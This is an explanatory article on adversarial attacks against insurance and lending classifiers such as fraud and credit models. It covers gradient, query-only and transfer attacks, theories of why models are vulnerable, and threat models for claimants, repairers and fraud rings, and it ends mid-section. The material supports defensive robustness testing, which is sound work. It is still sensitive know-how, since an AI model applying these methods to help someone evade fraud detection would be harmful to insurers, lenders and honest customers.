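# Adversarial examples in insurance and finance: testing classifiers against deliberate manipulation

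## What adversarial examples are, and where insurers and lenders use classifiers

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong output that suits them. The best-known examples are photographs. In one, changing the pixels of a panda picture by amounts too small to see makes an image-recognition network label it a gibbon. Insurers, banks and lenders mostly use simpler models, which take in application forms, claims and payment records. People can gain or lose money depending on the output of these models, so some will try to manipulate it. Researchers have developed standard tests of how easily altered inputs mislead a model, and a firm can run the same tests on its own fraud or credit model.

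### One claim, one score

A classifier is a model that sorts cases into classes, such as "suspicious" and "routine". Usually the model computes a score, and a rule then compares that score with a threshold.

In an invented motor claim, a driver says a stranger's car hit his in a car park and asks for €4,800 in repairs. He bought the policy three weeks before the accident and reported the accident eleven days after it happened. The insurer's fraud model uses these details and perhaps forty others to give the claim a score of 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1. The insurer's threshold is 0.50, so the claim goes to an investigator. If the score had been 0.46, the insurer would have paid without further review.

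The threshold is a business choice, because a lower one catches more fraud but also keeps more honest customers waiting. Some systems use two thresholds. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) describes SpamBayes, a spam filter that uses two thresholds to label each message as spam, legitimate or unsure, depending on its score. A claims department could use two thresholds to decide whether to refuse, pay or review each claim.

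Suppose the driver's claim is false. He guesses that late notification counts against him and changes a date, and the score drops to 0.46, which flips the decision. The altered claim is an adversarial example. In this kind of attack, which researchers call evasion, the attacker manipulates the input to a model already in use without changing the model.

Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025), in *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning via a Systematic Literature Review*, give the usual formal definition, which comes from image research. Let $f$ be the classifier and $x$ a record whose true class is $y$. An adversarial example $x^{adv}$ meets two conditions:

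$$f(x^{adv}) \neq y \quad \text{and} \quad \|x^{adv} - x\|_p \leq \epsilon$$

An adversarial example is an altered record that the model gets wrong even though it lies close to the original. Closeness is measured by some distance $\|\cdot\|_p$, and the perturbation budget $\epsilon$ is the largest change the test allows. For example, a fraudulent payment might pass as legitimate once the amount goes from 100 to 101 euros. The definition does not account for the attacker's costs or gains from the change.

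### Poisoning, plain error and honest change

A poisoning attack corrupts the model's training data. A fraud ring might file harmless-looking claims for a year in the hope that the next version of the model will treat its pattern as normal. The US standards agency NIST (2025) publishes a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, and according to the OECD's catalogue of AI policies, the part on predictive models covers evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks. In *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection*, Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues (2023) regard evasion as more pressing than poisoning for payment fraud. Fraudsters generally cannot reach the training set, and a payment processor handles so many transactions that even a large group would struggle to inject enough of its own to affect the model. But they add that frequent retraining may give the most recent data disproportionate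 weight, which makes poisoning somewhat easier.

Every classifier gets some cases wrong even when nobody has manipulated them. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) separated these ordinary errors from those caused by an attacker. They trained a standard spam filter on messages from a linguistics mailing list, 481 of them spam. The filter missed 94 of the 481 when the messages were unaltered. After a simulated spammer added up to 20 innocent words to each message, it missed all 481, so evasion caused the other 387 misses. The filter made two mistakes on the 2,412 legitimate messages both before and after the attack, so complaints about misclassified legitimate mail would not have revealed it. The simulated spammer knew every parameter of the filter, which makes this a worst case.

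Honest change is the hardest of the three to tell from evasion. When a motorist starts keeping the car in a locked garage and updates the form, the premium rightly falls because the risk has fallen. Dyrmishi and colleagues give the reverse case, in which switching "employed" to "unemployed" on a loan application is a tiny change by most distance measures but, if it is true, gives the lender good reason to refuse. This problem hardly arises with photographs, because a panda with slightly different pixels is still a panda, but with a form one has to ask whether the outcome the model is meant to predict has changed along with the input.

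That question also settles some awkward cases. A borrower might pay off a credit card the week before applying for a loan and run the balance up again the week after, which leaves the chance of default unchanged. If the model approves a loan that it would otherwise have rightly refused, the application is an adversarial example, even though every field on it is true.

The behavior of a whole population can also change without any intent to deceive, as when customers begin to shop online or drive less. Data scientists call this concept drift, and they have methods for updating a model as it happens. Dalvi and colleagues point out that these methods allow for data that changes over time, but not for change that is "a function of the classifier itself". Evasion is this kind of change, because spammers pick different words when the filter is retrained.

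### From spam filters to loan applications

The 2004 spam experiment is among the earliest work on adversarial examples. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) trace the field to Dalvi and colleagues and to other spam research from the same period. They call it a misconception that the field began in 2014 with images, where many later papers start. Spammers were already doing by hand what the researchers formalised, misspelling suspicious words and padding messages with harmless ones. In 2005 they began to put the text inside images, and once filters could extract it, they added random noise to the images.

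Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the phrase "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They found that they could make image-recognition networks misclassify a picture by changing it too slightly for people to notice. Random noise had much less effect. The networks still correctly labelled about half of the handwritten digits under so much noise that people could hardly read them, but mislabelled every digit with far smaller, purpose-made changes. A fair share of other networks, including some trained on different data, also misclassified the same altered pictures. This matters outside image research because an attacker may be able to practise on their own model.

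A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offered a quick way to compute such changes from the model's gradient (how the model's error responds to each input) and argued that simple linear models have the same weakness. In the paper's panda example, the network gave "panda" a probability of 57.7% for the original picture and "gibbon" 99.3% for the altered one. Image networks still have this problem, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) defines it in much the same terms after a decade of attacks, defences and attempted explanations.

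Work on tables of records came later. Dyrmishi and colleagues date the first such attack to 2018, against systems that detect network intrusions. They identify the first general treatment as *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2019), by Ballet, Renard and colleagues, a group that included researchers at the insurer AXA. Ballet and colleagues imagined a bank customer who fills in false information to get a loan. They reasoned that an expert would check income much more closely than, say, the number of pets, so their method penalises changes to the fields that matter most to an expert. On four public credit datasets, it flipped the model's decision in almost 95% of cases, though the rate on one dataset was lower, at 86%.

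That figure is striking, but it is weak evidence about real applicants because the simulated customer had full access to the model. The researchers also dropped every category field without a natural order and allowed fractions in whole-number fields, so a customer might not have been able to submit the altered application. Research on finance is also sparse. Of the 53 papers that Dyrmishi and colleagues reviewed in 2025, 19 concerned cyber security and five concerned financial applications.

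### Where the classifiers sit

A 2018 survey of European motor and health insurers by EIOPA, the EU's insurance supervisor, found that 55% were already using AI and another 24% were testing it. *Adversarial AI in Insurance* (Luciano, Cattaneo and Kenett, 2023) cites that survey and describes where insurers use such models and what manipulation would do in each case.

In underwriting, the insurer decides whether to accept a customer and on what terms. Someone who distorts the information behind that decision appears less risky than they are and so pays too low a premium. One such customer causes a small loss, but Luciano and colleagues warn that if many do it, the insurer misjudges its whole customer base and sets aside too little in reserves.

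Pricing models are less clearly classifiers, since they typically estimate how often a customer will claim and how much each claim will cost. Pricing becomes a classification problem when the insurer sorts customers into risk bands. Researchers have published few attacks on models that predict numbers. Dyrmishi and colleagues counted 61 distinct attacks on tabular models, and 58 of them target classification.

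Insurers can use a model to sort incoming claims into those to pay at once and those to examine. A person manipulating the model wants a false claim to look routine, or a real one to look more expensive than it is, and a forged photograph may work as well as a false entry on the form. Banks and card companies similarly score payments for fraud, usually within a stream of other transactions. Lenders score applicants for the risk of default.

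The model seldom works alone. In the card payment systems that Lunghi and colleagues describe, automatic checks block some cards outright, a model scores transactions, and human investigators examine the suspicious ones, sometimes well after the payment has gone through. Because of this delay, a fraudster cannot tell from a successful payment whether the card will still work the next day. Many of the model's inputs also summarize a card's past use, which nobody can rewrite with a single purchase.

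A claims department can follow the same pattern, applying fixed rules first (is the policy in force, does the accident date fall within it?), then the model, then human review. Suppose it receives 10,000 claims a month and its investigators have time only for the 200 with the highest scores. The threshold is then the 200th-highest score, so whether an altered claim escapes investigation depends partly on the other claims submitted that month. This also weakens the human check, because investigators never see a false claim that drops out of the top 200. In the loan scenario of Ballet and colleagues, an expert may look at the altered form, so the alteration has to be subtle. Here, a crude alteration may be enough if it gets past the fixed rules and keeps the claim out of the top 200.

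### Reading a fraud model's results

All of these models work mainly on tabular data, with one row per claim or applicant and one column per field. Fields that hold categories, such as region, must first be converted to numbers. One-hot encoding gives each region its own column, with a 1 in the column that applies and a 0 in the rest. Analysts often standardise number fields by subtracting the column's average and dividing by its standard deviation, so that a change of 1 means one standard deviation whether the field is income or vehicle age. Many robustness tests express their perturbation budget in these units, which are convenient for computation but not very informative to an underwriter.

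Gradient-boosted trees are a common model for such data. Training builds hundreds of small decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the trees before it, and the score is the sum of the trees' outputs.

If 100 of the 10,000 claims are fraudulent and the 200 files that investigators open contain 60 of them, the other 40 are false negatives, frauds that the model let through as routine. Analysts grade this result by precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged claims that are fraudulent, here 60 out of 200, or 30%. Recall is the share of all frauds that the model flagged, here 60 out of 100, or 60%. Accuracy is useless for this purpose because a model that flagged nothing would classify 99% of the claims correctly, compared with 98.2% for this model.

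Precision and recall both depend on the threshold. PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve, avoids this by covering all thresholds. The analyst lowers the threshold step by step from the highest score to the lowest, plots precision against recall at each step, and measures the area under the curve. A perfect ranking has a PR-AUC of 1, while a random ranking's is about the share of frauds in the data, which here is 0.01.

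If 20 of the 60 detected fraudsters alter their claims enough to drop out of the top 200, and 20 honest claims take their places, recall falls to 40% and precision to 20%. The 20 honest customers must wait while an investigator reviews their claims. The insurer's loss is still unknown, because the 20 missed claims could be for scratched bumpers or written-off cars. Some fraudsters may also have had to reduce their claims so much to avoid detection that the insurer ended up better off.

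In a 2004 model by Dalvi and colleagues, each alteration to a message costs the spammer something, each message that gets through earns something, and the spammer leaves a message alone when the cost would exceed the gain. Image research replaced both quantities with the distance between the original and altered inputs. That made sense for images, and the standard tests for tabular models have largely inherited it. These tests typically report robust accuracy, the share of test cases that the model still classifies correctly after an attack within a given budget. An insurer needs to know how much money it will lose to people who find out how its model responds and adapt what they submit, so the question is how much robust accuracy helps it estimate that loss.

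## How a small change in the input flips a decision

Robust accuracy depends on how well the tester searches for altered records that flip the decision. The search is easiest to follow in a linear model such as logistic regression, which multiplies each field by a weight and adds up the results.

### One hundred small shifts

In an invented example, an insurer's fraud score uses 100 standardised fields, each with a weight of +0.05 or −0.05. The weighted sum, plus a constant, gives the log-odds of fraud, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of fraud to the probability of no fraud. The insurer's threshold for investigation is log-odds of 0, a 50% probability of fraud. One false claim has log-odds of 0.3, a 57% probability, so it goes to an investigator.

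Suppose the claimant can shift every field by 0.1 standard deviations, down where its weight is positive and up where it is negative. Each shift lowers the log-odds by 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005, so 100 shifts lower them by 0.5. The log-odds fall to −0.2, the probability falls to 45%, and the claim passes, although no field has changed much.

If the claimant controls only ten of the fields, the same shifts lower the log-odds by 0.05, to 0.25. The probability is then 56%, and the claim still goes to the investigator. To flip the decision, he would have to move all ten fields by a little over 0.6 standard deviations each, or a single field by a little over six.

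Goodfellow and colleagues generalize this to a linear model with $n$ inputs whose weights have average size $m$. If an attacker moves each input by $\epsilon$ in the harmful direction, the score changes by $\epsilon m n$. The total effect therefore grows with the number of inputs, even though each input still moves by only $\epsilon$. An attacker can alter all 784 pixels in a small picture of a handwritten digit, whereas a claim form might supply forty details, some of which come from the insurer's own files rather than from the claimant.

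The same arithmetic explains why random noise has so little effect. If typing errors moved each of the 100 fields up or down by 0.1 at random, most of the effects would cancel, and the log-odds would typically change by about 0.05, well short of the 0.3 fall needed to flip the decision. An insurer that tests its model with random errors will therefore learn almost nothing about what a deliberate attacker could do.

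### Measuring the size of a change

A perturbation budget needs a rule for measuring changes, which mathematicians call a norm. If $\delta_i$ is the change to field $i$, the three usual norms are

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}, \qquad \|\delta\|_1 = \textstyle\sum_i |\delta_i|$$

The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any one field, L2 is the straight-line distance between the two records, and L1 is the total size of the changes across all fields. The table shows three ways the claimant can lower the log-odds from 0.3 to exactly 0, where any further decrease flips the decision.

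| Change to the claim | L-infinity | L2 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 fields by 0.06 each | 0.06 | 0.60 | 6 |
| 10 fields by 0.6 each | 0.60 | 1.90 | 6 |
| 1 field by 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

A test with an L-infinity budget of 0.1 allows only the change in the top row. An L2 budget of 2 also allows the ten-field change, and an L1 budget slightly above 6 allows all three. A report that a model is "robust at 0.1" therefore means little unless it names the norm. Some researchers also count the number of fields changed, called L0, which ranks the rows in the opposite order. A claimant who falsifies one field by a large amount makes a small change under L0 but a very large one under L-infinity.

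### Following the gradient

In a neural network, the effect of a field depends on the values of the others, so the attacker cannot read the right direction off a list of weights. He can compute it for a particular record from the gradient $\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)$, which shows how the loss $L$ (the error of a model with parameters $\theta$ on record $x$ of true class $y$) responds to each field. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), with which Goodfellow and colleagues altered the panda picture, uses it once:

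$$x^{adv} = x + \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The tester computes the gradient of the loss for the original record, keeps only the plus or minus sign of each entry, and moves every field by $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. The size of each entry is not needed because an L-infinity budget lets each field move by up to $\epsilon$ regardless of the others, so the attacker gains most by moving every field the full amount. The tester then clips the values, which means resetting any that fall outside the valid range to the nearest limit. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) illustrates clipping with pixel intensities limited to 0–255.

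For the 100-field fraud score, FGSM reproduces the claimant's shifts exactly, and for any logistic regression it finds the most damaging change within the allowed limit. Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on a logistic regression that separated handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. Changing each pixel's value by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1 raised the error rate to 99%.

In a more curved model, the gradient at the original record is only a good guide nearby, so one large step can go wrong. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard test for neural networks. With a step size $\alpha$ smaller than $\epsilon$, each step is

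$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\Big(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

where $\Pi_\epsilon$ stands for projection, which returns the record to the nearest point within the budget. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Choose a random starting point within the budget around the original record.
2. Compute the gradient there and move every field by $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss.
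3. Project. With an L-infinity budget of 0.1 and steps of 0.03, a field that has already moved by 0.09 would reach 0.12, so the tester sets it back to 0.10.
4. Repeat the second and third steps a fixed number of times, then start again from other random points and keep the result with the highest loss.

The tester chooses the number of steps and restarts. A test with too few steps can make a model look stronger than it is. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) used 50 steps, each a quarter of the budget, and five restarts.

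Mądry and colleagues tested how much the starting point matters by running PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no other attack relying only on gradients would do much better. Their evidence comes from handwritten digits and small photographs, and a rare, much worse alteration that gradients do not lead to could still exist. Only a mathematical proof, known as certified robustness, rules out every change within the budget.

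FGSM and PGD take a budget and look for a flip within it. DeepFool turns the question round and looks for the smallest change that flips the decision. For a linear score $f(x) = w^\top x + b$ with its threshold at zero, a survey titled *Adversarial Examples* (2017) gives the exact answer, measured in L2:

$$\delta = -\frac{f(x)}{\|w\|_2^2}\, w$$

In the fraud example, $f(x)$ is 0.3 and $\|w\|_2^2$ is 100 × 0.05² = 0.25, so each field moves by 0.06, as in the top row of the table. For a curved model, the tester makes a linear approximation at the current record, takes the step that would reach the threshold if the approximation were exact, and repeats from the new record until the predicted class changes. The original paper, *DeepFool* (2015), reports smaller alterations than earlier methods on three datasets and eight classifiers. DeepFool calculates a distance to a flip for each record,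 so an insurer can see which claims are close to the threshold. For a curved model, a smaller change than the one DeepFool finds may also flip the decision.

Lenders can run all three methods on their own models. Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, applied them to loan records from the online lending platform Lending Club and altered only fields that an applicant can change. The formulas do not impose that restriction. They also allow half a dependant or a total that no longer matches its parts, so attacks on tables need further rules to keep the records valid. Niewzwaag and colleagues tested a logistic regression, a neural network and a transformer (a newer type of neural network), all of which have gradients. Gradient-boosted trees, which their literature review says outperform traditional credit scoring, do not have useful gradients.

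### Decision trees flip at a line

A decision tree compares fields with fixed cut-off values, called splits. Suppose an underwriting model made of boosted trees classifies drivers as standard or high-risk, and many of its trees split declared annual mileage at 10,000. A driver who declares 10,050 miles falls on the high side of those splits. He would get the same score at 10,001 miles, but at 9,950 he would fall on the low side.

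If the affected trees together contribute 0.4 less on the low side of their mileage splits, the driver's log-odds of being high-risk drop from 0.3 to −0.1 and the decision flips. If mileage has a standard deviation of 4,000 miles, he has changed one field by 0.025 standard deviations, or 100 miles. The linear score needed a change of six standard deviations in one field to flip the decision. But a driver who declares 14,000 miles gains nothing from these splits until he lowers that figure by 4,000, so two drivers with the same score can be at very different distances from a flip.

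A tree-based model's score is constant between splits, so its gradient there is zero, and at a split the gradient is undefined. FGSM uses the sign of the gradient, so a zero gradient leaves the record unchanged. A tester who ran a gradient attack on such a model would report that every correct decision had survived, even though the attack had not changed any records.

The flat stretches also make it easier to search for changes to a single field. All mileages between two neighbouring splits give the same score, so the tester need only try one value from each stretch. If ten changeable fields have 50 splits each, 500 trials cover every possible change to any one field. Covering every combination of changes would take 51¹⁰ trials, more than 10¹⁷. To test changes to several fields at once, the tester can use a more efficient search or an attack that needs only the model's outputs.

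### Attacks that only query the model

The gradient methods are white-box attacks, in which the attacker has the model's parameters. An insurer testing its own neural network has them, but a claimant usually does not. In a black-box attack, the attacker submits records and learns from the model's outputs. Depending on the method, the attacker needs either the score for each record or only the decision.

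Square Attack needs the scores. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, designed it for images as a random search. The attacker picks a square patch of the picture at random, changes its pixels by the full budget, and submits the result. He keeps the change if it lowers the margin, which *On the Robustness of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2024) writes as

$$f_y(x^{adv}) - \max_{k \neq y} f_k(x^{adv})$$

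The margin is the score of the true class minus the highest score of any other class, and the prediction flips once the margin falls below zero. *Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis* (2022) describes how the Square Attack shrinks its squares on a preset schedule, making large changes early and fine adjustments later.

Square patches suit photographs because neighbouring pixels are related. The order of columns in a table is arbitrary, so a tester would change a random group of columns instead. Using the full budget each time helps with trees, because a large change can cross a split where a small one would leave the score unchanged. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that the attack needed on average 1.8 to 3 times fewer queries than the best comparable method on a large set of photographs, and that it sometimes beat white-box attacks.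 An insurer can therefore learn from running it even when gradients are available, because the search does not need them to be informative.

HopSkipJump works with even less information. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) assumes that the attacker sees only the final decision, such as "pay" or "investigate". The attacker first adds random noise to the record until the decision changes (*Back in Black*, 2021). The altered record passes but may look nothing like the original claim. The attacker then tests the record halfway between the two, keeps the half of the interval in which the decision changes, and repeats. Ten such queries locate the point where the decision changes to within about a thousandth of the original distance.

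Starting from a record at the threshold, the attacker submits many slightly different versions and notes which pass. He averages the changes that pass and subtracts those that fail to estimate which direction moves a record further from rejection. He takes a step in that direction and then searches back towards the original claim. Each round should end with a passing record closer to the original than the last. The method also runs on tree models, which have a threshold even though their scores have no slope, but it may need many queries to estimate a direction because their boundaries are made of steps.

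Chen and colleagues report that HopSkipJump needs far fewer queries than earlier attacks of its kind. But a claimant would have to file a claim in his own name for each query, and the answer may take days. An employee with access to a copy of the scoring system could run thousands of queries in an afternoon.

### Attacks from a substitute model

An attacker who cannot query the model can train a substitute on similar data, run a white-box attack on it, and submit the altered record to the real model. If the alteration also works there, researchers say it transfers. The substitute does not have to be a good copy. In the 100-field fraud score, suppose the substitute has the correct sign for 85 weights and the wrong sign for 15. Shifting every field by 0.1 takes 0.425 off the log-odds and adds 0.075 back, which leaves them at −0.05, and the claim passes with a fraud probability of 49%. With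 only 75 correct signs, the log-odds end at +0.05 and the claim fails. The break-even point is 80 correct signs. If the attacker can shift each field by 0.2, just over 65 are enough.

Mądry and colleagues trained image classifiers on attacked pictures and measured how well they withstood further attacks. Under the strongest white-box attacks in their tests, the networks still classified 89% of digits and 46% of small photographs correctly. Under the weaker black-box attacks, including transfer, the figures were over 95% and 64%. A lender that tests its model only with transfer attacks may therefore overestimate its robustness, while white-box tests alone measure its performance against an attacker who knows far more than most applicants.

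Dyrmishi and colleagues calculate the transfer rate by dividing the number of examples that fool the target by the number that fooled the substitute, so the rate can be high even when most attempts fail. If an attacker tries 200 records, 50 fool the substitute and 40 of those also fool the lender's model, the transfer rate is 80%, although only a fifth of the attempts flipped the lender's decision. They also describe hybrid attacks, in which the attacker starts with an alteration found using the substitute and refines it with a few queries to the real model.

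### Why models have this weakness

Researchers disagree about why small changes have such large effects. Goodfellow and colleagues attribute them to linearity in many dimensions, as in the fraud score. They argue that neural networks behave almost linearly because designers choose components that are easy to train. The logistic regression's 99% error rate shows that linearity alone can be enough to make a model vulnerable. For deeper networks, they cite as evidence that FGSM, which treats the network as linear, still made one deep network misclassify 89.4% of digits.

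Goodfellow and colleagues also compared the mistakes of different models. When a simple linear classifier and the deep network both misclassified a picture made to fool the deep network, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. A third type of model, which responds only to inputs close to stored patterns, agreed with the deep network in 54.3% of such cases. These results fit the idea that deep networks resemble linear models and share their weaknesses, although the researchers acknowledge that this idea does not explain every mistake.

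Linearity explains how small effects add up. It says less about why training gives so much weight to inputs that are easy to disturb. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, answer that those inputs really do help to predict the right class. They define a feature as any number computed from the input, $f(x)$, scaled to have an average of zero. With the two classes written as $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if

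$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \geq \rho > 0$$

so that it tends to agree with the class. It is robustly useful if it still agrees after the worst change $\delta$ in an allowed set $\Delta$:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x + \delta)\Big] \geq \gamma > 0$$

A feature can help predict fraud and still be easy to manipulate. Suppose that false claims ask for round sums more often than honest ones do. A model that learns this pattern will catch more fraud, but the pattern will no longer apply to a false claim if the claimant changes the amount from €4,800 to €4,812.

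Ilyas and colleagues tested this idea on a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They altered each photograph slightly so that an ordinary network mistook it for another class, then relabelled it with that wrong class. A person would see, for example, a dog labelled "cat". A new network trained only on these relabelled pictures correctly classified 63.3% of unaltered photographs, compared with 95.3% after normal training and about 10% for guessing. The pictures' visible content could not have taught the network the right classes, so the small alterations must have carried real information about them.

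A harder version gave every picture of one class the same wrong label, so the visible content consistently pointed to the wrong answer. The new network still reached 43.7% accuracy. The result held up when Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated both versions in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, getting 62.0% on the first and 33.4% on the harder one. The theory also explains transfer, since two models trained on similar data tend to pick up the same fragile patterns.

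Later work has narrowed the claim that fragile features are real properties of the pictures. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested whether these features stay useful under other training methods. They scored usefulness as accuracy relative to a model trained the same way on ordinary pictures. On one dataset, fragile features scored 0.645 under ordinary training with labels, but only 0.074 under contrastive learning, in which a network learns from unlabelled pictures by matching different versions of the same one. Robust features scored 0.880 and 0.775 respectively. Li and colleagues conclude that fragile features are shortcuts tied to one style of training. This is a serious objection to the claim, but it gives insurers little reassurance, because fraud models generally learn from labelled past cases.

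Other alterations do not use predictive patterns. Ilyas and colleagues had allowed for this possibility, and Crawford and colleagues tried to measure it. For each network they attacked, they trained four more copies from different random starting values. If an alteration also changed the copies' outputs, it had probably used a pattern in the data. If it affected only the original network, they counted it as a bug in that network. In a normally trained network, about 40% of successful alterations were close to pure bugs when pixel values could change by up to 3 steps out of 255, compared with 0.2% when they could change by up to 8. Small random crops, flips, rotations and colour changes restored the original label for about 86% of alterations designed not to work on other networks, compared with under 5% for ordinary attacks.

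If the same holds for tabular data, some of the flips found by a robustness test that allows only very small changes to a record result from chance in one training run. Those flips might vanish when the insurer retrains its model, and a fraudster working from a substitute model would be unlikely to find them. A tester can check by running the same altered records through several retrained copies of the model.

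A newer explanation is based on superposition, in which a neural network represents more features than it has internal dimensions by letting the features overlap. Changing one feature then slightly changes others, and an attacker can combine many of these side effects. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, trained small artificial networks that represented 100 features with 20 internal units. Broadly, networks with more overlap were more vulnerable, and training on attacked inputs reduced the overlap. In a real image network, they could test only whether this training reduced overlap, and they had to measure overlap indirectly.

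Stevinson and colleagues could calculate the best attack on their artificial networks from the pattern in which features overlapped, and the alterations that PGD found closely matched it. As the patterns in different networks became more alike, the share of attacks that transferred between them rose from 5% to 98%. They present superposition as one sufficient cause among several. It cannot be the only cause, because logistic regression is also vulnerable and has no internal layer in which features could overlap.

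The explanations are compatible, and for a linear fraud score the first two describe the same weights. Training gives weight to many fields that help to predict fraud, so a claimant can add up small changes across them. The experiments behind the disagreement used images or artificial data, so it remains unclear how far each explanation applies to boosted trees on claims data. The round-sum example does apply to trees, because a tree can split on that pattern as easily as a neural network can learn it.

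The tester chooses the allowed set $\Delta$, and that choice determines which features count as fragile. Ilyas and colleagues prove for a simple statistical model that vulnerability comes from a mismatch between the distance measure that limits the attacker and the natural scale of variation in the data. An L-infinity budget of 0.1 standard deviations allows the same change, in standard deviations, to the age of a policy, which the insurer has on file, as to the mileage a claimant types into a form. It also rules out a large lie about a single field that nobody checks.

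## Deciding who could manipulate what

A perturbation budget limits how much a record's fields may change, regardless of who changes them. A threat model describes a particular attacker's goals, knowledge and resources, and what they can change. The tester writes the threat model before choosing an attack because it determines which fields the attack may alter and how many attempts it gets.

### The parts of a threat model

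Security researchers usually describe an attacker by goal, knowledge, capabilities and strategy. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, object that most research applies this description only to the model, although an attacker has to get past a system of rules, models and people. An insurer or lender can usefully split capabilities into the features an attacker can change and the number of tries they get, and add the consequences of being caught. The attacker's strategy then follows from the other parts of the description.

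A test should count a changed label as a success only if the attacker would profit from the change. A fraudster, for example, wants the model to label a false claim "routine", but gains nothing when an honest claim goes to an investigator.

Attackers usually have partial knowledge of the system. A claimant, for example, knows every question on the form but not the model's weights. Lunghi and colleagues call such cases grey-box in their 2023 survey. Apruzzese and colleagues add that people assessed by some systems may never learn whether the system acted, when, or why. A claimant whose payment arrives after nine days cannot tell whether the model or a staff absence caused the delay.

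How many times someone tries to fool a classifier depends on the expense and risk of each attempt. An online insurance quote is free, but anyone who files a false claim puts their name to a false statement. MIB's *The UK's top policy fraud hotspots revealed* warns that even a small lie to lower a premium can put someone on Britain's Insurance Fraud Register, which makes insurance harder to get for years, and may lead to a criminal charge.

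### Where each field comes from

To decide which features are mutable, the tester notes who supplies each of the model's inputs. Some are self-reported, such as annual mileage, declared income or the description of an accident. A third party verifies others, such as a credit-bureau record or a repair estimate. The firm computes the rest, such as the number of earlier claims or a card's average spending over the past month.

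Many computed fields depend on something the customer typed, so the customer can manipulate them indirectly. The driver in the invented motor claim bought his policy 21 days before the accident and reported the accident 11 days after it. If he gives an accident date six days later than the true one, the insurer's system computes 27 days and 5 days, and both changes probably favour him. A tester who freezes all computed fields will miss this attack. Letting the two fields vary separately will produce impossible records, because they must add up to the 32 days that the insurer knows passed between the purchase and the report.

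Summaries of past behaviour, such as average monthly spending, are mutable but slow and expensive to move.

Third-party verification protects a field only if the third party is independent. The British insurer Aviva (2026) reports a growing role for "professional enablers" who attach themselves to claims and inflate the costs. They include a small number of loss assessors, who prepare property claims for customers. A claimant cannot control an honest garage's repair estimate, but the estimate is self-reported if the garage is the attacker, so the tester has to classify the fields again for each actor.

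### Five actors

The table fills in a threat model for five actors a British insurer, lender or card issuer might face. The entries are illustrative, and a firm's own investigators should correct them.

| Actor | Goal | Knowledge | Mutable features | Tries | If caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant shading a declaration | Lower premium, or a loan the lender would refuse | Questions on the form; the price or decision | Mileage, job title, main driver, declared income | Dozens of quotes; few loan applications | Refusal or cancellation; fraud-register entry |
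| Claimant inflating a loss | Larger payment without an investigation | The claim form; advice from friends or online | Amount, items lost, description, accident date | One, or a few over many years | Loss of the whole claim; possible prosecution |
| Repairer or medical provider | Higher fees on many claims | Which past invoices the insurer paid or queried | Labour hours, parts, treatment sessions, reports | Hundreds a year | Loss of the insurer's business; possible prosecution |
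| Card thief | Payments before the bank blocks the card | General workings of fraud detection; not the card's history | Amount, time, merchant | A few per card | Loss of the card; prosecution if identified |
| Organised ring | Steady income from many policies, claims or cards | Pooled results of earlier attempts; perhaps an insider | All of the above, plus identities and witnesses | Hundreds, under many names | Prison for some members |

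A lone claimant and a fraud ring may submit identical forms, but they pose different risks to the model. The claimant has one attempt and risks losing the genuine part of the claim along with the false part. A ring can learn from a refused claim and file the next one under another name. Aviva describes a case in which fraudsters deliberately caused a collision and claimed £470,000 for injuries and hire cars. They produced witnesses in court who, according to video evidence, had not been at the scene. An attack limited to small changes in a few fields would not generate such a claim.

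A claimant who inflates a claim also has a different goal from the usual evader. He lies to get more money, and a larger amount may well raise his fraud score. He needs to know how much he can add before an investigator looks, so the test has to record the amount that gets through as well as whether the classifier's decision flips.

### A card thief who learns by trying

Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues (2025), in *FRAUD-RLA*, turned a threat model of the card thief into a working attack. They divide the fields of a transaction into three groups:

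$$x = \langle x_c, x_k, x_u \rangle$$

The thief chooses the controllable features $x_c$, such as the amount. He can see but not change the known features $x_k$, such as the card number. He can neither see nor change the unknown features $x_u$, which summarise the past use of the card and the payment terminal. The detection system $f$ returns 1 if it blocks the payment and the card, and 0 if it accepts the payment.

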